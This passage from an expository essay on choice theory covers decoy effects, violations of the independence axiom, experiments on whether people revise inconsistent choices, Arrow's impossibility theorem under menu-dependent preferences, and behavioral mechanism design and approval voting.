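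With this limit, choices can violate menu independence again, but we must decide what people may reasonably care about before we can tell whether they have violated it. Most experiments with decoy beers are easy to judge, since a $1.80 beer is the same beer whether or not a worse one is offered with it. Simonson's experiment is harder to judge because some students expected the class to evaluate their choices. A student who wanted a beer that was easy to defend had a reason to care about the decoy.

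The same reply is available for the independence axiom. Somebody who turns down a certain million and wins nothing may feel much worse than somebody who wins nothing from a long shot. Let ordinary nothing have utility 0, $1 million 10 and $5 million 12, and let *r* be the utility of winning nothing after giving up a certain million. The popular choices then require that

0.11 × 10 > 0.10 × 12 + 0.01 *r*

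0.10 × 12 > 0.11 × 10.

Both hold if *r* is below −10, so the regret would have to lower utility by more than the million raises it. If $5 million has a utility of only 11.1, an *r* below −1 is enough. So regret can most easily explain the pattern for people who were already close to indifferent.

Savage's numbered tickets make this explanation harder to defend. When one option is a certain million, a person who turns it down gets nothing only by drawing ticket 1. In the other choice, a person who takes the 10 per cent chance of $5 million and draws ticket 1 would also have won a million by choosing differently, and so has just as much to regret. The explanation works only if losing a certain million hurts in a way that losing a possible one does not. Savage himself reversed one of his two choices after looking at the problem this way and wrote, "I have corrected an error."

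### What people decide on reflection

Experiments can test whether other people would follow Savage. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people who had violated the axiom an argument for it, gave those who had obeyed it an argument against it, and then let them all choose again. Violations persisted, but the study had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about the conditions before asking about any particular lotteries. They showed participants several rules in pictures, with colored circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants could let it choose for them or choose for themselves. Under the menu independence rule, for example, a participant would pick one of three lotteries, and the rule would then pick the same one from a pair. Participants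 later made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

Because some people may go along with any rule an experimenter offers, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of menu independence, someone who picks a lottery from three must pick the other one from the pair. Eighty-three per cent of participants adopted menu independence, and the same share adopted the independence axiom. Only 12 per cent adopted the opposite of menu independence, and 14 per cent the opposite of the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck also repeated the test of the axiom online with 500 people.

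The table shows what participants did when their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted. The remaining few either changed something but stayed inconsistent, or changed both the rule and their choices.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu independence | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Its opposite | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% |
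| Independence axiom | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence axiom, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

People who violated menu independence usually changed their choices to follow it, but participants hardly ever changed a choice to follow the opposite rule. Some of these questions included a decoy lottery, which only one participant chose, so the changes bear directly on the attraction effect. With the independence axiom, most people kept their original choices, and online participants were exactly as willing to change them to fit the opposite rule as to fit the axiom.

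Online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer. Below-average scorers changed their choices to fit the axiom in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. Above-average scorers changed their choices in 27 per cent and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent. If violations were mistakes that careful thought corrects, we would expect the opposite.

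Nielsen and Rehbeck pooled all six conditions they tested to reach their main conclusion. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data for each condition separately, so that people with many violations no longer counted for more. Participants revised their choices to fit a condition reliably more often than to fit its opposite in only two cases, menu independence and transitivity. For the independence axiom, the difference was not reliable in the laboratory or online.

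Bayle and colleagues then ran an online experiment on menu independence with 451 Americans. Participants who had adopted the rule and violated it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average. Those who had adopted the opposite rule and violated that corrected 7 per cent. The difference is reliable, but both figures are small. In the laboratory data, the corresponding figures are 71 and 17 per cent, but they are based on only 35 and 13 people. Just over half of the online participants also adopted the opposite rule, which suggests that many had not understood it or were not paying attention. So people regard some of their violations of menu independence as mistakes, but we don't know whether they would correct most of them or only a few.

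Bayle and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the results on the independence axiom. People may reject the axiom, or mixtures of lotteries may be too complicated for them to see that they have violated it. Bayle and colleagues cite two recent experiments as evidence for the first explanation. Both were larger than Slovic and Tversky's, and in both, people again kept violating the axiom after being given an argument for it.

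In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) tested branch independence without using mixtures. Branch independence is the part of the independence axiom at issue in Allais's problem, and it says that changing a result shared by two lotteries should not change the preference between them. Participants saw what each lottery would pay for every number from 1 to 100, so the shared part was visible. The study also tested three other conditions, though not menu independence. It dropped the opposite rules, which critics thought had made the standard ones look better by comparison, and let all participants reconsider all their choices.

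Across the four conditions, nearly 70 per cent of the violations that the researchers could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and rejected the condition. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for branch independence. The researchers could classify about half of the participants, and 52 per cent of these intentionally violated at least one condition. These percentages partly reflect the choice of lotteries, which came from earlier studies where the wish to avoid regret had led people to violate the conditions. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone would obey the axiom if they understood it.

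### Counting only the choices that never conflict

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. Nielsen told Caltech, where she works, that if you pick apples over oranges at the store, an economist concludes that you prefer apples, and it sounds crazy to reply that you like oranges more. But when someone picks apples one time and oranges another, the economist has to decide which choice reflects their preference.

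Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggested in 2009 that we accept a ranking only if no choice contradicts it. Under their rule, *x* is better than *y* for a person who never chooses *y* when *x* is available. The farmer never plants *A* when *C* is available, so *C* is better than *A*. But the farmer sometimes chooses *B* over *A* or *C*, and sometimes chooses *A* or *C* over *B*, so the rule doesn't rank *B* against either.

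These rankings can never form a cycle. If they did, we could offer the person everything in the cycle at once. Each option would be worse than another on the menu, so the person could not choose any of them, yet they must choose something. Suppose the coffee drinker, offered all three cups, takes the cup with two lumps. This contradicts the preference for one lump over two, so the rule drops that preference. It keeps the other two, so two lumps are better than three and three are better than one. One more choice by the drinker is therefore enough to decide which preference to give up, which we could not do from the money pump.

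Bernheim and Rangel's rule treats violations of the independence axiom differently. Someone who takes the certain million in one of Allais's choices and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the other has chosen from two menus with no lottery in common, so the choices don't contradict each other and both count. They would conflict only if the person chose differently between the same lotteries presented in different forms. This happened when people preferred the 3,000 in Kahneman and Tversky's two-stage game but the 4,000 when they saw the same overall chances in one stage.

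Under this rule, a single careless choice can erase a ranking that a hundred others support. Bernheim and Rangel let an observer leave out choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The experiments on reflection might supply such evidence about violations of menu independence, at least for people who correct themselves. The choices of Sen's polite guest would also conflict under the rule, even though the guest isn't confused, unless we first describe the last apple as a different option.

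### Inferring a preference from the procedure

We can learn more from conflicting choices if we know how the person made them. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, the traveller books hotel *C* when choosing between *A* and *C*, but *A* when *B* is also available. Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank *A* and *C*. Rubinstein and Salant show how to work backwards from the choices. When adding *B* makes the traveller abandon *C* for something other than *B*, we can infer that *B* eliminated *C*. The choice between *A* and *C* alone then shows that the traveller prefers *C* when nothing has been eliminated.

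This inference is reliable only if the assumed procedure is correct, and different procedures can lead to the same choices. If a shopper picks the competitor from two beers but switches to the target when a decoy is added, the shopper may not have noticed the target until the decoy brought it to mind. In that case, the choice made with the decoy shows the real preference. But the decoy may instead have stretched the range of quality and made the competitor's lead look smaller, in which case the choice made without it may be the better guide. Both theories have some support, and they imply opposite preferences.

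Rubinstein and Salant also warn that consistent choices may not show what a person prefers or what is good for them. They imagine someone who receives two job applicants' files in alphabetical order and always picks the one on top without reading either. An observer would think that the person prefers the first candidate. They also imagine someone who, because of a mental fault, always chooses whatever makes them least happy. That person's choices satisfy menu independence, and a single ranking explains them all, but that ranking is the reverse of what is good for the person.

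### Do true preferences emerge with experience?

The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but need time to discover them. They make biased choices when a task is unfamiliar, but considered ones once they have enough practice and enough at stake. On this view, we should count only the choices of experienced people.

In their 1979 article, Kahneman and Tversky had similarly stated, without evidence, that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, suspects that this was a tactical concession to economists. By 1996 Kahneman was arguing against Plott, objecting to treating rational choices as normal and using psychology only to explain errors. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge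 distances correctly on a clear day. A theory that explained only the illusions would miss this. According to Starmer and Sugden, Kahneman thought that people make most choices intuitively and that these choices depend on what comes to mind at the time. If so, people may have no consistent underlying ranking for experience to uncover.

The evidence also weighs against Plott's claim. Sugden and three colleagues tested it around 2000 and found that people often kept violating expected utility after repeating the same tasks for real money, sometimes in a market.

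Kahneman still thought that some choices reveal more than others. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he wrote that people feel some of their choices are closer to their "true self", such as those they make when calm and with time to think. As an example, he gave two questions that he and Tversky had asked about whether someone would buy a theatre ticket after a loss. In one, the person has lost a ticket, and in the other, cash equal to its price. People who heard about the ticket first often said no, then changed their answer to yes after hearing about the cash. Those who heard about the cash first said yes and stayed with it. Kahneman concluded that people trust the answer about the cash more.

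The test does not always settle which choice to count. When Kahneman and Tversky showed people that they had given conflicting answers about the disease that would kill 600, people were dumbfounded and had no sense that either answer was the true one. Kahneman thought that people can sometimes tell us which of their choices to count, and that when they can't, there is no true preference to find.

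Sugden doubts that people think of a true self as consistently as this requires, because someone's opinion about which of their selves is the real one may depend on when we ask. Earlier, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he criticised economists who try to "purify" preferences by removing the effects of bad reasoning, inattention and weak will, expecting a consistent ranking to remain. The three argued that a person who reasons perfectly could still feel more like eating cake when it is at the front of the counter. This breaks no rule of logic, so removing all the errors might leave the inconsistency in place.

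I think this is right about cake but less convincing about decoys, because people can see on reflection that the third beer gave them no reason to switch. Sugden's own answer is to stop looking for the true preference and ask what opportunities people have. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that it is good for people to be able to get whatever they might want to choose, whether or not their wants are consistent. By that standard, a shopper loses nothing when a decoy appears, since both original beers are still on the shelf at the same price. The standard is less useful to a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient, or to a committee choosing one policy for everybody, because the people affected don't get to choose for themselves.

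## Arrow's theorem when individual preferences depend on the menu

A committee that must choose one policy for everybody needs an aggregation rule, and Arrow's theorem limits what such a rule can do. The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a fixed set of more than two options. In the standard version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

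- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible preference profile.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer.
- *Arrow's independence condition*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

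Although each condition looks mild, the independence condition links the results for the 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 ways that three people can rank three options if we allow ties.

### Why no rule meets all five

A set of people is *decisive* if, for any two options, the group ranks one above the other whenever everyone in the set does, whatever anyone else thinks. Weak Pareto makes the whole group decisive, and a dictator is a decisive set of one. To prove that a dictator exists, we only need to show that every decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set, because we can then shrink the set until one person remains.

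If a set of people can decide how the group ranks one pair of options, they can decide every pair. Suppose the group ranks *x* above *y* whenever the members of the set prefer *x* to *y* and everyone else prefers *y* to *x*. Suppose also that the members rank a third option *z* below *y*, while everyone else ranks *y* above both *x* and *z*. The group ranks *x* above *y* by assumption, and *y* above *z* because everybody does, so it must rank *x* above *z*. This holds however the outsiders rank *x* and *z*, and under the independence condition the group's ranking of *x* and *z* depends only on how individuals rank those two options. The members can therefore put *x* above *z* without anyone's help, and similar steps cover every other pair.

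Now split a decisive set into two parts, and suppose that people have these rankings:

- The first part ranks *A* above *B* above *C*.
- The second part ranks *B* above *C* above *A*.
- Everyone else ranks *C* above *A* above *B*.

Both parts prefer *B* to *C*, so the group ranks *B* above *C*. If the group also ranks *B* above *A*, the second part is decisive, because everyone else prefers *A* to *B*. Otherwise, the group ranks *A* at least as high as *B* and therefore above *C*. Only the first part prefers *A* to *C*, so the first part is decisive.

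In Condorcet's cycle, three people who each choose consistently put *A* above *B*, *B* above *C* and *C* above *A* by majority vote. Arrow's proof also involves only consistent people, so the violations that experimenters find in individuals, such as falling for a decoy, cannot be the cause of his result.

A cycle makes the group's choice depend on which pairs it compares first. If the three people first settle *A* against *B* and *B* against *C*, and then compare the winners, they choose *A*. If they begin with *A* against *C* and *B* against *C*, they choose *B*. In the second edition of his book, Arrow gave this as a reason to require a group ranking. In 1950 he thought that recent Congresses had shown the pattern in their handling of three proposals: no federal aid to education, aid to public schools only, and aid to public and parochial schools.

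Some preference profiles produce no cycles under majority rule. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule gives a ranking if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies to either side of their favorite. In the encyclopedia's example, three bears choose the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold, and Baby likes it warm but prefers hot to cold. Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one. Black's result avoids Arrow's impossibility by giving up unrestricted domain.

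### Where the theorem assumes fixed rankings

Arrow assumed that each person ranks all the options before knowing the menu. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* calls complete and transitive individual preferences the starting point of modern social choice theory. Unrestricted domain therefore covers every ranking but not every way of choosing. For example, it leaves out choices like Morgenbesser's, which depend on the menu.

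People may have good reasons for lacking a ranking. Nurmi imagines someone comparing three universities on research, teaching and external impact. The universities rank *A*, *B*, *C* on research, *B*, *C*, *A* on teaching and *C*, *A*, *B* on impact. If the person weighs the criteria equally and, of any two universities, prefers the one that is better on most criteria, they will prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, which is Condorcet's cycle in one person's preferences.

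Problems can arise even with two options. Nurmi adapts a voting paradox to a person who judges two candidates, *X* and *Y*, by five criteria on each of three issues.

| Criterion | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education policy | Better on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant education | *X* | *X* | *Y* | *X* |
| Experience | *X* | *Y* | *X* | *X* |
| Negotiating skill | *Y* | *X* | *X* | *X* |
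| Expertise | *Y* | *Y* | *Y* | *Y* |
| Political network | *Y* | *Y* | *Y* | *Y* |
| Better on most criteria | *Y* | *Y* | *Y* | |

Someone who works along the rows finds that *X* wins on three of five criteria, while someone who works down the columns finds that *Y* wins on every issue. So we can't assume that asking people about pairs, and ignoring their choices from larger menus, will always uncover a settled preference.

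### A decoy in a five-person vote

Suppose five people vote on *A* and *B*, and three of them prefer *A*. Then somebody adds *C*, which is worse than *B* in every respect, and one of those three comes to prefer *B*.

| Voter | Ranking of *A* and *B* alone | Ranking with *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A*, *B* | *A*, *B*, *C* |
| 2 | *A*, *B* | *A*, *B*, *C* |
| 3 | *A*, *B* | *B*, *A*, *C* |
| 4 | *B*, *A* | *B*, *C*, *A* |
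| 5 | *B*, *A* | *B*, *C*, *A* |

*A* wins the first vote by three to two. In the second, *B* beats *A* by three to two and beats *C* unanimously. The group has switched from *A* to *B* because of an option that nobody wants, which violates menu independence. But majority rule has not violated Arrow's condition, because the condition applies only when every individual ranks *A* and *B* the same way in both votes, and voter 3 does not.

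Any rule that picks *A* in the first vote, obeys Arrow's condition, and treats all voters alike and all candidates alike has to pick *B* over *A* in the second. Three people prefer *A* to *B* and two prefer *B* to *A* in the first vote, and these numbers are reversed in the second. Only these preferences may count, and it doesn't matter who holds them, so the second case is the first with the candidates' names exchanged, and the result must change too. A dictatorship of voter 1 would have kept the group's choice the same, but only by ignoring the person who changed.

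If voter 3 had stayed with *A*, majority rule would still have elected *A*, but the Borda count would have elected *B*, as in the earlier example with the same rankings. The same reversal can therefore come from the rule or from the voters, and we have to compare the ballots, not just the winners, to tell which. Arrow's condition restricts how a rule uses people's rankings, not how people form them.

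It therefore offers no protection against somebody who nominates *C* to help *B*. How much protection a group needs depends on the size of the effect. The decoy in this example moves a fifth of the voters, but in the 1982 experiment of Huber and his colleagues, the target gained 9.2 points on average, which would turn a 60 to 40 defeat into one of 50.8 to 49.2. Even if voters respond to decoys as those students did, an ordinary decoy would change the winner only if the race was already close. Only experiments with ballots can show whether voters do respond that way.

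### A new vote for every menu

The group can deal with voter 3 by treating each menu as a separate problem. It asks people what they prefer given the present options, applies its rule and ignores what they would prefer on other menus. On any single menu, a person whose ranking depends on the menu is an ordinary voter. The five people choose *A* from two options and *B* from three, and each time they get what most of them want.

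Arrow's theorem still applies when individual preferences depend on the menu. If a menu has at least three options, people could rank them in any way, and the group must rank them too, then all five conditions can apply to that menu alone, and no rule meets them all. Similarly, according to Peitler and Schlag's *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024), Amartya Sen showed in 1993 that the impossibility remains when the group's ranking may differ between menus, as long as its ranking of each pair depends only on how individuals rank that pair.

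The group can escape Arrow's result if it needs only a winner and may use people's rankings of everything on the menu, as in an ordinary election where each person votes for their favorite. But then a losing candidate's withdrawal can change the winner even if no voter has changed their mind, so the group's choices can reverse in cases where its members' preferences do not.

Voter 3's ranking on a menu is also unclear. If voter 3 fills in the ballot by picking the best option, then the best of the rest, the result is *B*, *A*, *C*. If the ballot instead has voters compare one pair at a time, voter 3 may well put *A* above *B*, as when only those two were on offer, so the design of the ballot could decide the election.

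The organisers might strike out any option that everybody ranks below another, including *C*, but they would have to do so before people saw the list. In one of Simonson's experiments, students' choices between two batteries shifted when the question described a third battery that was out of stock.

### Groups of people who follow some other pattern

The mathematician Gil Kalai, who had worked with Rubinstein and Spiegler on choices that no single ranking explains, asked whether Arrow's theorem still holds when individuals' choices follow some pattern other than a ranking. Saharon Shelah proved in *On the Arrow Property* that it does, under very general conditions.

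Shelah represents each person by a choice rule drawn from a class of rules that people might follow. One such class contains the rules that pick the best option on the menu according to some ranking. Another contains the rules that pick the second best, as when a guest politely leaves the largest slice of cake and takes the next largest. The class must be *symmetric*, meaning that if it contains a rule, it also contains the same rule with the options renamed.

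The group's choice from a menu may depend only on the menu and on what each person picks from it. This serves as Arrow's independence condition, because what people would pick from other menus cannot affect the group's choice. If everybody picks the same option, the group must pick it too. The group's choices must also form a choice rule in the same class as its members' rules. For instance, a group of second-best choosers must behave like a second-best chooser.

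Shelah proves that such a procedure always follows one particular person, unless the class contains every possible choice rule. His proof covers menus of a fixed size, and it is enough for the menu to include at least seven options and leave out at least seven others.

The theorem does not cover menus of only two options, but they illustrate the problem. Suppose three polite guests have Condorcet's rankings of three slices of cake, and each takes the worse of any two. From *A* and *B*, guests 1 and 3 take *B*. From *B* and *C*, guests 1 and 2 take *C*. From *A* and *C*, guests 2 and 3 take *A*. If the group follows the majority, it takes *B* over *A*, *C* over *B* and *A* over *C*, and no single ranking of the slices makes the group's choice the worse one in every pair.

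The theorem's exception covers holding a new vote for every menu. If individuals may choose in any way, so may the group, and it can take the most popular option from each menu. The impossibility arises only if individuals' choices follow a pattern that the group's choices might not.

It is less clear that the theorem covers people who respond to decoys. Adding a cheap beer with a rating of 40 makes people more likely to choose a beer at the same price with a rating of 50. A symmetric class must allow us to exchange the two beers' names, so it must also include somebody who becomes more likely to choose the worse beer when the better one is added. Experimenters have no reason to expect such people. Black's condition is not symmetric either, since warm porridge always lies between hot and cold, and majority rule works under that condition. The requirement that the group share its members'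 pattern is also less appealing here. Arrow wanted groups to choose rationally, but a committee whose members fall for decoys has no obvious reason to fall for them in the same way.

### Letting the group's ranking depend on the menu

Many people seem willing to let a group's choice depend on the menu. *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem and Experimental Tests of Preference Aggregation* (Davies 2010) reports surveys in which people saw the rankings of a few imaginary voters and chose an option for them. When three voters preferred *X* to *Y* and two preferred *Y* to *X*, 34 of 35 people chose *X*. Other people saw the same five voters' rankings with a third option, *Z*, included. One voter ranked the options *Z*, *X*, *Y*; two ranked them *X*, *Y*, *Z*; and two ranked them *Y*, *Z*, *X*. Of these people, 38 of 39 chose *Y*, although each voter's preference between *X* and *Y* was the same as before.

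The second set of rankings produces a majority cycle, in which *X* beats *Y*, *Y* beats *Z* and *Z* beats *X*, so majority rule picks no winner. *Y* has the highest Borda score. People attending the annual meeting of the Public Choice Society, who might be expected to know Arrow's theorem, showed the same pattern as other respondents. Respondents came somewhat closer to ignoring the third option when Davies told them it was unavailable.

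Peitler and Schlag work out what happens to aggregation if we relax either of these restrictions a little. Individuals in their theory have fixed preferences over lotteries that satisfy expected utility. A planner ranks the options on a menu, and lotteries over them, under five conditions:

- *Rationality*: on every menu, the planner's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- *Strong Pareto*: if everybody finds *x* at least as good as *y*, so does the planner, and if somebody also strictly prefers *x*, the planner does too.
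- *Anonymity*: exchanging the preferences of different people does not change the planner's ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the planner's ranking of the menu does not depend on people's preferences over options outside it.
- *Menu independence*: removing options from the menu does not change how the planner ranks the rest.

No rule satisfies all five, which is unsurprising because the first three are stronger than the corresponding conditions in Arrow's theorem. Peitler and Schlag keep those three and weaken one of the others using the notion of *comparable* options. An option is comparable to a set of others if, for each person, some lottery over those others is exactly as good. This means nobody thinks it better than their favorite of the others or worse than their least favorite.

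Peitler and Schlag's first theorem requires the planner's ranking of the remaining options to stay the same when an option leaves the menu, but only if that option is comparable to those that remain. If there are *n* people and at least 2*n* + 4 conceivable options, exactly one rule satisfies this condition and the other four. They call it *menu-contingent utilitarianism*. It scales each person's utilities so that their worst option on the menu gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds up the utilities across people.

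The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, by which the planner must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. To find the weights, Peitler and Schlag consider a menu with one option for each person, which is that person's favorite and which everyone else ranks joint last. The planner has no reason to favor any of these options and so must be indifferent between them, which means that every person's utility, measured from 0 to 1, has the same weight. They then show that adding similar options to another menu, and taking them away again, leaves the planner's ranking unchanged, so the equal weights apply to that menu too.

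On a menu of two options, everybody gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, which makes this rule the same as majority voting. The five voters therefore choose *A* over *B*. Now add *C*, and suppose that voter 3 does *not* switch, since individuals in this theory never do. Voters 1 to 3 give *A* a utility of 1, *C* a utility of 0 and *B* something in between, say *b*. Voters 4 and 5 give 1 to *B* and 0 to *A*. The totals are

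*A*: 3

*B*: 2 + 3*b*.

If *b* is greater than one third, *B* wins and the group reverses its choice, this time because of the rule. Voters 1 to 3 think *C* is worse than both *A* and *B*, so *C* is not comparable to them and the theorem allows the change.

The arithmetic is the same as in the range explanation of the attraction effect, with voters in place of attributes. *C* widens the range for voters 1 to 3, so their preference for *A* over *B* counts for less. The planner may have learned something useful, that these voters do not mind *B* very much compared with *C*. But somebody who wants *B* could get the same result by proposing an option that *A*'s supporters would hate.

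Peitler and Schlag's second theorem keeps full menu independence and weakens the other restriction. People's preferences over options outside the menu may now affect the planner's ranking, unless those options are comparable to the rest. The only rule that satisfies these conditions is *setting-contingent utilitarianism*, which sets each person's worst *conceivable* option at 0 and their best at 1. Adding *C* to the menu makes no difference, because *C* was already conceivable. If *b* is greater than one third, and nothing more extreme is conceivable, *B* wins even when only *A* and *B* are on the menu and three of the five people prefer *A*.

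An example from Pearce shows why a planner might want to consider outcomes that are not on the menu. Under *x*, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer *x*. If the planner also considers outcomes in which one of the four dies instead, each child's utility can run from 0 for dying to 1 for having 1,001 toys. If a toy is worth a thousandth of that range, each of the four gives *x* a utility of 1 and *y* a utility of 0.999. The total for all five children is 4 under *x* and about 5 under *y*.

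The two rules can also disagree about ordinary policies. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist that could charge students $20 and adults $35, or, if the law forbids different prices, $30 to everyone. The single price gives consumers a larger total surplus, $82,500 against $71,250. But as a share of the surplus each group would get if the product were sold at its cost of zero, students' surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.06, while adults' rises only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are the same size, the setting-contingent rule favours separate prices, while the menu-contingent rule gives a tie because it counts only which policy each person prefers.

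Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where fairness depends on what the parties can achieve, and the setting-contingent rule for public policy. They advise against going beyond these two, because a planner who could choose the context freely could justify almost any decision. The setting-contingent rule still leaves some of that freedom, since someone has to decide which outcomes are conceivable.

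Neither theorem covers voters whose preferences change with the menu. A planner could compute the menu-contingent totals from people's preferences given the current menu. But removing a comparable option might change those preferences, and therefore the planner's ranking, so the first theorem's guarantee would no longer hold. The setting-contingent rule requires each person's utilities for options that are not on offer, and someone whose preferences depend on the menu has no single set of these utilities.

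### Designing procedures for inconsistent people

Whoever runs a group decision also influences which menus the group's members face. *Implementation theory* studies how to use this influence. A designer wants the outcome to depend on people's preferences but doesn't know them, so sets up a *mechanism*, in which each person sends a message and the messages determine the outcome.

In 1986 the economist Leonid Hurwicz extended the theory to participants without consistent preferences. He had in mind participants who represent groups, such as the department heads a university president consults about a new policy. A head who speaks for a department will often violate menu independence even if none of its members do. But Hurwicz's version is useful only when participants may find several options on a menu acceptable. *Behavioral Implementation* (Geoffroy de Clippel, 2012; published in the *American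 Economic Review* in 2014) covers people who choose exactly one option from each menu but do so inconsistently.

Given the others' messages, each message a person could send leads to some outcome, so the person faces a menu of outcomes. De Clippel calls a set of messages an equilibrium if everyone gets the outcome they would choose from their own menu. This definition requires only that people choose something from each menu.

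In standard theory, if each person in a mechanism has a message that is best whatever the others do, the designer can replace the mechanism with one that asks people for their preferences, and can drop every message that nobody would use. When choices depend on the menu, dropping an unused message may change what people choose, so the designer may have to keep some "decoy messages", as de Clippel calls them, for people to still want to tell the truth.

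De Clippel also needs a new definition of efficiency, because the usual one refers to what people prefer. He counts *x* as efficient if we can give each person a menu from which they would choose *x*, and these menus together include every option. In the five-person vote, *A* is efficient because voter 1 would choose it from all three options, and *B* is efficient because voter 4 would. *C* is not, since nobody would choose it from a menu that includes *B*. If everyone chooses consistently, this definition is the same as the usual one. De Clippel proves that some mechanism always has exactly the efficient outcomes as its equilibrium outcomes.

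De Clippel's definition is stricter than one based on Bernheim and Rangel's rule, under which *x* is better than *y* for people who never choose *y* when *x* is available. Suppose the options are the letters of the alphabet and everyone always takes the earliest letter, except that one person takes *z* from any pair containing it. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, no letter is better than *z* for that person, so *z* counts as efficient. It is not efficient under de Clippel's definition, because the others would take *z* only from a menu containing nothing else, and that person only from a menu of at most two letters, so their menus together cover at most two letters of the alphabet.

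Arrow-like limits return if the designer wants a single outcome every time. Suppose there are at least three possible outcomes, the chosen one must be efficient, and the designer can't rule out any combination of clear first, second and third favorites. De Clippel proves that one person's clear favorite must then always win, so the others can matter only when that person has no clear favorite. For example, a hiring committee could let one member decide unless that member is prone to the attraction effect, in which case another member decides.

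The designer has more freedom when the bias has a known form. De Clippel imagines people who want to eat well but can resist only one temptation at a time. Offered salad or pizza, such a person takes the salad. If there is also an even more tempting burger, the person cannot resist both and takes the pizza. Suppose three people like this are each put in charge of one dish. Each may propose that dish and state a number, and the group eats the dish with the highest number. If the burger is winning, the person in charge of the salad can choose only between burger and salad, so they resist the burger and state a higher number. Once the salad is winning, the other two can each replace it with only one dish, which they can resist. The salad is the only equilibrium, although any of the three would have taken the pizza if choosing alone from all three dishes.

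De Clippel left open whether a single condition could identify every rule that a designer can implement for people whose preferences depend on the menu. In *Behavioral implementation by individual-based rights structures*, Korpela, Lombardi and Zachariassen have since fully characterized the rules that can be implemented by assigning rights to individuals.

The salad mechanism depends on people considering only the menu that the designer has in mind. The person in charge of the salad can bring about only two outcomes, but has presumably heard about all three dishes. Suppose the pizza is winning and the burger still tempts this person even though it is unavailable, just as the out-of-stock battery influenced Simonson's students. Resisting both dishes is too hard, so this person may let the group eat pizza instead of salad.

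## Experiments with ballots, candidates and policies

### Ballots that rate each candidate

Some voting rules appear to escape Arrow's problem because they don't ask for rankings. Under *score voting*, each voter gives every candidate a mark, say from 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Under *approval voting*, voters tick as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most ticks wins. If a losing candidate withdraws and nobody changes their marks for the others, the winner stays the same. Horn puts this first among approval voting's advantages in *Three Unique Virtues of Approval Voting*. He adds that it avoids majority cycles and that nobody can steer its result by setting the agenda.

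But voters may change their marks. Suppose three of five voters prefer *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, and the other two want only *B*. Suppose also that each of the three ticks every candidate above the widest gap in their ranking.

| What the three voters think of *C* | Ticks for *A* | Ticks for *B* | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as good as *B* | 3 | 2 | *A* |
| Much worse than *B* | 3 | 5 | *B* |

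In both cases, *C* gets no ticks and the same three voters prefer *A* to *B*. If *C* withdraws, a voter who ticks both remaining candidates no longer affects the result, so anyone who prefers *A* should tick *A* alone, and *A* wins.

Score voting has the same problem, because a voter who wants to use the whole scale will give 10 to the best candidate on the ballot and 0 to the worst. Divided by ten, these scores are the utilities that Peitler and Schlag's menu-contingent rule adds up, and under that rule adding *C* to the menu can reverse a choice. Both voting rules are therefore menu independent only if voters judge each candidate on a fixed scale, regardless of who else is running.

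### Choosing among job applicants

Sidney Siegel proposed the widest-gap rule in 1957 to explain what people find acceptable. Under this rule, someone choosing among $10,000, $9,000 and $8,900 accepts only the $10,000. If the last sum is $100 instead, $9,000 becomes acceptable too. Donald Harnett suggested in 1967 that groups choose whatever is acceptable to the most members, which is the formal rule in approval voting.

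In 2003, Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Watanabe presented evidence that changing the worst option can move the line people draw between acceptable and unacceptable options. That line is less stable than a person's ranking, so approval voting, which counts how many voters accept each option, may be unstable too.

Ohtsubo and Miller (2008), in *Test of a Level of Aspiration Model of Group Decision Making*, looked for the same instability in discussion groups. They asked Japanese undergraduates to imagine hiring one of three applicants for a job that needed good English and interpersonal skills. The first experiment used these scores.

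| Applicant | English test | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 750 | 75 |
| *B* | 600 | 95 |
| *C*, with poor English | 230 | 70 |
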